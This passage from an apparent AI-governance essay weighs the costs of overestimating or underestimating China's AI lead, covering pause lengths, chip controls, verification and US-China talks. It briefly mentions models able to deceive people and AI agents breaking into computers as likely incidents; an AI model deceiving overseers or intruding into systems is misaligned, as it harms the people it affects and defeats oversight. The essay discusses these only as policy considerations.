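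Some people also concluded that American chip controls had failed. DeepSeek had trained V3 on H800 chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with the original controls and sold legally to China until Washington tightened the rules in late 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. R1 showed that a company could do a great deal with the chips it had, but it was poor evidence that more chips would not have helped.

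R1 drew a quick reaction. Nvidia lost almost 600 billion dollars in market value on 27 January, though its shares had recovered by the summer. President Trump called the model a wake-up call for American industry, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would bring forward some releases. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a law to cut off AI trade and research cooperation with China. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In April, the government restricted sales of another Nvidia chip, the H20, and allowed them again that summer.

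Some of this happened before the panic over R1. Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety on the day DeepSeek released the model, and the next day he announced a plan for $500 billion of private investment in data centres. The panic then gave people who already wanted to move faster a powerful example.

### The costs for a government that pauses

Underestimating the rival does the most damage if it leads to a pause longer than the lead. The harm then depends partly on how soon officials notice the mistake. In the earlier example, a six-month pause on a two-month lead leaves the country four months behind a rival that keeps its normal speed. If officials notice after three months and companies need one more month to restart, the country falls only two months behind. York's reconstruction looks reassuring because the Americans would have kept up much of the related research while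 they waited. A company that had lost its research staff could not restart so easily.

A government that thinks its rival is far behind may also neglect to protect its models. The CIA's analysts thought a shortage of uranium would cancel out whatever the Soviets gained from spies or German scientists. Officials today could assume that a country short of chips would gain little from stolen model weights. A theft during a pause would let the rival catch up immediately, and the leader would not be moving ahead.

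Officials who expect years of warning also put off preparing for the rival's system. In 1949, Conant thought that Americans had relied so heavily on the atomic monopoly that they had neglected their conventional forces. An equivalent mistake in AI would be to leave hospitals, banks and power companies with vulnerable software because the best hacking models were American. Even without overtaking the United States, China could do great damage to unprepared targets with a model six months behind the frontier.

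The surprise can then lead to reckless acceleration. Truman's all-out hydrogen bomb programme began before anyone had done the calculations that would have shown the existing design to be useless. According to Hirsch and Mathews, Fuchs's exposure strengthened support for the programme, although what he had told the Soviets about the bomb was misleading. Officials who restart AI development after a similar shock might skip safety tests to make up lost time. They would then lose some of the safety the pause had gained as well as part of the lead.

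The table uses the earlier invented example to compare underestimating the rival with overestimating it. The rival is either two or eight months behind, and the government chooses between racing and pausing for six months. For each mistake, the table gives the extra loss compared with the better choice, counting a catastrophe as 1.

| Assumptions | Pausing when the lead is two months | Racing when the lead is eight months |
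|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| A safe win by the rival costs the leader nothing | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| The AI Futures Project's higher risks of catastrophe | 0.13 | 0.35 |

In the original example, underestimating the rival is nearly four times as bad as overestimating it. With the AI Futures Project's risk estimates, overestimating is almost three times as bad, because the pause prevents so much danger and the rival's carelessness adds so much. In the middle row, the two errors are about equally bad. Someone who says one error is always worse is therefore making a claim about how dangerous AI is and how bad a rival's victory would be.

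The table leaves out harms from both overestimating and underestimating the rival. Racing against an imaginary threat can provoke the rival to race in earnest. A pause that ends in a humiliating surprise can make it politically impossible to pause again, even when the lead is long enough to allow it.

Underestimating a rival also has different consequences for analysts than overestimating one. In late 1950, the government broke up the CIA office that had forecast a Soviet bomb in 1953. Steury writes that the missed bomb was the most prominent specific failure critics cited. An analyst who misses a rival's breakthrough can be proved wrong in a day, while an exaggerated threat may take years to disprove, as the missile gap did. Analysts therefore have a reason to favour higher estimates after a surprise, and officials considering a pause should allow for that.

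## Options that depend less on the estimate

Some policies do much less damage than others when officials misjudge the lead. The six-week pause in the earlier example is one of them, because it was better than racing whether the rival was two months behind or eight. But most of these policies use up part of the lead, so a government can't adopt all of them in full.

### Slowing within the shortest likely lead

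A government can size its slowdown by the short end of the estimate instead of the middle. If analysts think the lead is probably seven months but might be four, officials plan for four. They also keep some time in reserve, because they would have to notice that the rival was close, decide to restart and bring the companies back to full speed. The longest slowdown that fits is

t = L / (r − s) − d.

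How long a leader can slow down without being overtaken depends on its shortest likely lead, how fast each side moves during the slowdown, and how long a restart takes. If the shortest likely lead is four months, the rival keeps its normal speed, and a restart takes six weeks, the leader can stop completely for two and a half months or run at half speed for six and a half before it must begin the restart. This assumes the leader stays at its reduced speed until the restart is complete. If the true lead is seven months, the leader still has three months of lead left after the restart in either case.

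"Shortest likely" also needs a number. In the earlier example, the six-week pause is better than racing only if there is less than about a 6 per cent chance that the rival is under six weeks behind. L should therefore be set so that the true lead has only about a one-in-20 chance of being shorter.

Fixed review dates matter because American companies will ask for an early restart after Chinese releases, and safety researchers will want more time to finish their work. Officials should write down beforehand what would end the slowdown, such as the theft of an unreleased American model, a Chinese government order moving several companies' chips into one project, or a Chinese model that beats its forecast on private American tests by two months or more. They should also write down what would extend it, such as a new Chinese flagship model that trails American models by as much as analysts had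 predicted.

The condition for ending the slowdown has to refer to a forecast because the measured gap is smallest on the day a Chinese company launches a flagship model. If the slowdown ended whenever the measured gap fell below four months, an ordinary launch could end it. A review held between launches will also have little new evidence, and officials should not be reassured by the lack of launches.

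In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader also holds back only until safety or its competitor catches up. A government that feared the rival winning, even with safe AI, would have to resume advancing well before the rival caught up.

This policy protects a government that has overestimated its lead. It does much less for one that has underestimated it, because a slowdown planned for a four-month lead leaves safety work undone if the lead is eight months. It can also fail if the rival's best system is hidden, since the signs that should end the slowdown might never appear.

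### Widening the lead first

Amodei wants to limit chip exports, protect against theft and copying, and restrict China's access to the machines that make advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Commerce Department issued its interim rule on remote access to chips on 16 November, according to a notice beside CNAS's *We Need AI Treaties. This Is How We Get Them* (2026).

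Each month these measures add to a lead makes overestimating that lead less dangerous, but the extended lead must still be at least as long as the pause. If they extended a two-month lead to five months, the rival would still pull ahead during a six-month pause.

Qian could find nobody in Washington to say how large a lead is enough, and warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. One answer is to use the formula above to calculate the lead needed for a stop of a given length. If the rival continues at normal speed and restarting takes six weeks, a full stop of six months needs a shortest likely lead of 7.5 months. A one-year stop needs 13.5 months, and a two-year stop needs 25.5. Measured leads of six to eight months would barely cover the six-month stop, and even the 24 months that Anthropic considers possible would not cover the two-year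 one. If a government published the lead it considered enough before tightening the controls, it would find it harder to keep raising that figure afterwards.

The measures may also push China to race. A columnist in The New Indian Express applies a race model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which one possible outcome is that the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. That situation ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when its chip supply is cut. The columnist complains that Amodei gives chips three paragraphs and sharing incident data with Beijing one sentence. The criticism is fair if the aim is for China to slow down too, but a wider gap does help if the aim is to make a lone American pause safer. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants, and the evidence on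 smaller leads does not settle that.

The measures differ in how much they provoke China. Better protection against theft denies China only what it could not openly claim a right to, and it helps however long the lead is. Chip controls hurt Chinese companies directly, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes new friction over them when the two presidents met in November.

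Chip controls can also make the lead harder to estimate. If the rule on remote access pushes companies from renting chips to smuggling them, which leaves fewer records, American analysts could face a weaker rival but know less about it.

### Spending the lead on safety work

A leader can also use its advantage to move people and compute from capability work to safety work without pausing. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant extent, and researchers had little to study. Now researchers can study these behaviours directly.

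The Institute for Progress's relation between compute and time gives a rough estimate of how much lead a company would lose by moving compute to safety work. If every halving of compute shortens the lead by 3.25 months, a company would lose at most about half a month by moving 10 per cent of its compute, and about a month by moving 20 per cent.

A mistake about the rival is therefore rarely disastrous. A government too alarmed to pause could still ask its companies to spend a tenth of their compute on safety research, which would give some protection if the alarm proved false. Publishing the results could also help if the alarm proved justified. In the earlier example, if the rival's risk of catastrophe fell from 30 to 10 per cent, the leader's loss from being overtaken would fall from 0.65 to 0.55. But some safety methods also make models more useful, and publishing those would speed the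 rival up.

No one yet knows how much safety each month of work produces. Companies could also relabel ordinary product work as safety research, which is one reason Amodei wants evaluators who can check a company's daily practices. Better safety research would not end the race by itself, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

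### A conditional offer to Beijing

The United States could offer to slow by a stated amount if China does the same and each side can verify that the other has slowed. If both slow equally, the gap stays the same, so neither needs to know its exact size. If China refuses, the United States has given up little. The offer guards against both overestimating and underestimating China's progress, provided that the checks work.

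*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the two countries lead a coalition to halt dangerous advances in AI while keeping current applications available. The agreement would limit how much computation developers may use to train a model and track AI chips to check compliance.

Tracking works well for chips that inspectors know about. Suppose every advanced chip has a registered location and inspectors compare a random sample with the register. If the owner has secretly moved 2 per cent of the chips, a sample of 150 will include at least one missing chip about 95 per cent of the time, however large the total stock. The audit can't find unregistered chips, so registration would have to start at the factory, in China as well as abroad, and there would have to be an amnesty or a search for smuggled stocks.

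According to a column in The New Indian Express, a known data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. The columnist contrasts Amodei's proposed speed limit on self-improvement with SALT, the American and Soviet agreement that capped missiles, which satellites could count. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where the parties could not detect them from a distance. A first AI agreement that followed this example would cover chips and large sites, and leave out the speed of research until somebody can measure it.

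A limit on training runs would also weaken over time. MIRI reported that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. If so, a developer could stay under a fixed cap and within a year build a model that once needed 16 to 60 times as much compute, so the cap would have to fall every year. The proposed agreement would also restrict dangerous research, but inspectors would find research much harder to check than a stock of chips.

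Verification research has not solved these problems. In the CNAS episode, recorded in June 2026, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress and Janet Egan of CNAS discussed what technology AI treaties would need and why it is hard to build. The two governments have not announced a joint trial of any of this technology.

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that Washington should hold talks with China but sign no treaty. A rival can openly leave a treaty and build while its former partners are still bound, as R Street says happened with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. It can also stay in and cheat, which AI makes easy to do and hard to detect. A short term and an automatic right to match any breach would address much of the danger of open withdrawal. They would not help against secret cheating, which can last a long time, as the Soviet biological weapons programme shows.

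*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, suggests a different bargain, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and the laggard gives up the most dangerous line of research. Cash payments would not work, because the leader would stop paying once it was too far ahead for the laggard to threaten it. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard strong enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. The bargain can survive imperfect monitoring. But when the stakes are high, it works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large, so it still depends on the estimate. It would also mean sharing technology that chip controls and anti-distillation measures are meant to keep from China.

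### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments are a long way from such a bargain. After a summit in Beijing, they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Xi's visit to Washington in September added a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that further talks were due in November. The American side calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue.

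VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports specialists' views on how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, then a shared threshold for telling the other side and technical staff to run the channel. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought September's limited results might be close to the most that relations allow, since China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

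In November, Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that Bessent said in the same round of remarks that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. On the day of the meeting, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).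 None of these announcements included a limit on capability or an inspection.

McGuire wants future talks to seek constraints on China's AI and modest ones on America's, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* disputes that goal. The Carnegie Endowment thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now and recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country takes its own steps. These steps don't require inspectors or an estimate of the lead. They make each country's systems safer, but neither country can be sure the other has slowed down.

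### Letting each side see more

Errors in the estimates are mostly about what companies have not released. Evaluators working inside the companies could reduce those errors, and Amodei calls them the key to verifying any promise to pace development. He compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In November, he reported that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

The most useful report for a foreign government would be narrow. An evaluator could confirm that a company has trained no model above a certain size since June without saying how its models work. Beijing would learn that American companies had slowed, but Chinese developers would get nothing to copy. Washington's estimate of Chinese progress would improve only if China allowed similar checks.

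Reporting how capable the systems are could do harm. Models of races suggest that two rivals who learn they are almost level may both cut corners, especially if a small advantage decides the outcome. If they learn that one is far ahead, the other may try to steal what it cannot build in time.

Even the incident channel would carry some of this information, because a government that reported a break-in by one of its agents would also reveal what its agents can do. Triolo expects that whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how well the two sides protect such details. Governments could share evidence of restraint first and compare strength only once they have some reason to expect a calm response.

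### Protecting the estimate itself

The estimate should be a range of probabilities, because a single figure does not show the probability on which the decision depends. Verbal estimates are little better. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the US agencies' standards for analysis, "very unlikely" means a chance of 5 to 20 per cent. The threshold between the two pauses in the earlier example, 16 per cent, falls inside that range, so an official told that a two-month lead was "very unlikely" would not know which pause to choose.

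Agencies should also record dissenting groups' own probabilities. Suppose one group puts the chance of a two-month lead at 5 per cent and another at 40. Merging them gives 22.5 per cent, which favours the six-week pause but hides the disagreement. If officials can see both figures and consider the groups equally credible, they can work out that learning which is right would lower their expected loss by about 0.03, as much as they gain by choosing the six-week pause over racing. That would give them a reason to gather evidence that could settle the disagreement. In 1960 the Army and Navy were in the minority and their lower forecasts were nearer the truth, though nobody could have known this from the footnotes alone.

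The people who assess the rival's progress should not also choose the policy. A department that wants to sell chips or fund an American AI project has a reason to prefer a particular estimate of the lead. Policymakers should choose the question analysts answer, such as how likely the lead is to be shorter than three months, and should judge for themselves how bad a Chinese win would be. Separating the roles is not enough, as Team B showed in 1976, when outsiders with firm views about Soviet aims replaced one error with another.

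Analysts also need a record of how accurate their judgments are. New Chinese models appear every few months, so analysts can forecast how each will score on tests and compare the forecast with the result. One common way to grade forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An analyst who gives a 20 per cent chance that a model will arrive within four months of the frontier gets 0.04 if it does not and 0.64 if it does, and lower totals are better. A few years of these grades would be a better guide to whom to believe than rank or reputation. They would be of little use for judging forecasts about hidden programmes, which never produce a result to grade.

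The American and British governments publish their tests of Chinese models, which lets legislators and researchers check what officials claim. If China stopped releasing its models openly, the testers would need another way to get access, perhaps paid accounts, which the developer could close.

### Three cases

If the lead is two months, a full six-week stop leaves only two weeks, which may be too little time for a restart. Moving 10 per cent of compute to safety work would use up those two weeks, so officials would have to choose one or shorten both. Chip controls would take effect too slowly to help, but better protection of model weights could start at once. A joint pause is most valuable with this lead, and it also depends most on its checks. A six-month joint pause would cut the loss in the example from 0.17 to 0.08, but only if China complied. It is better than stopping alone for six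 weeks if the chance of undetected cheating is below about 16 per cent.

If the United States leads by eight months, it could stop alone for about six and a half months and still be six weeks ahead. If it also moved a fifth of its compute to safety work, the stop would have to be about a month shorter. A joint pause would need much less verification, because China would still be behind even if it cheated for six months. The government would lose most by acting as if the lead were two months, and reviews at fixed dates are its main protection against that.

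**An unknown lead.** Officials who can't put a probability on either case can compare how far each choice could fall short of the best choice. The last row of the table is a six-week pause that the government extends to six months only if two reports both put the lead at eight months. Each report is right four times in five, and their errors are independent.

| Choice | Loss if the lead is 2 months | Loss if the lead is 8 months | Largest shortfall from the best choice |
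|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Pause for six weeks | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Pause for six months | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| Pause for six weeks, then extend if two reports agree | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The extendable pause is never the best choice, but it always comes close if the two reports are independent. If both drew on the same evidence and were wrong together one time in five, the loss with a two-month lead would rise to 0.27, worse than racing. Reports from two teams that read the same benchmark scores would count as one, so one team would need different evidence, such as chip counts or sources inside the Chinese companies.
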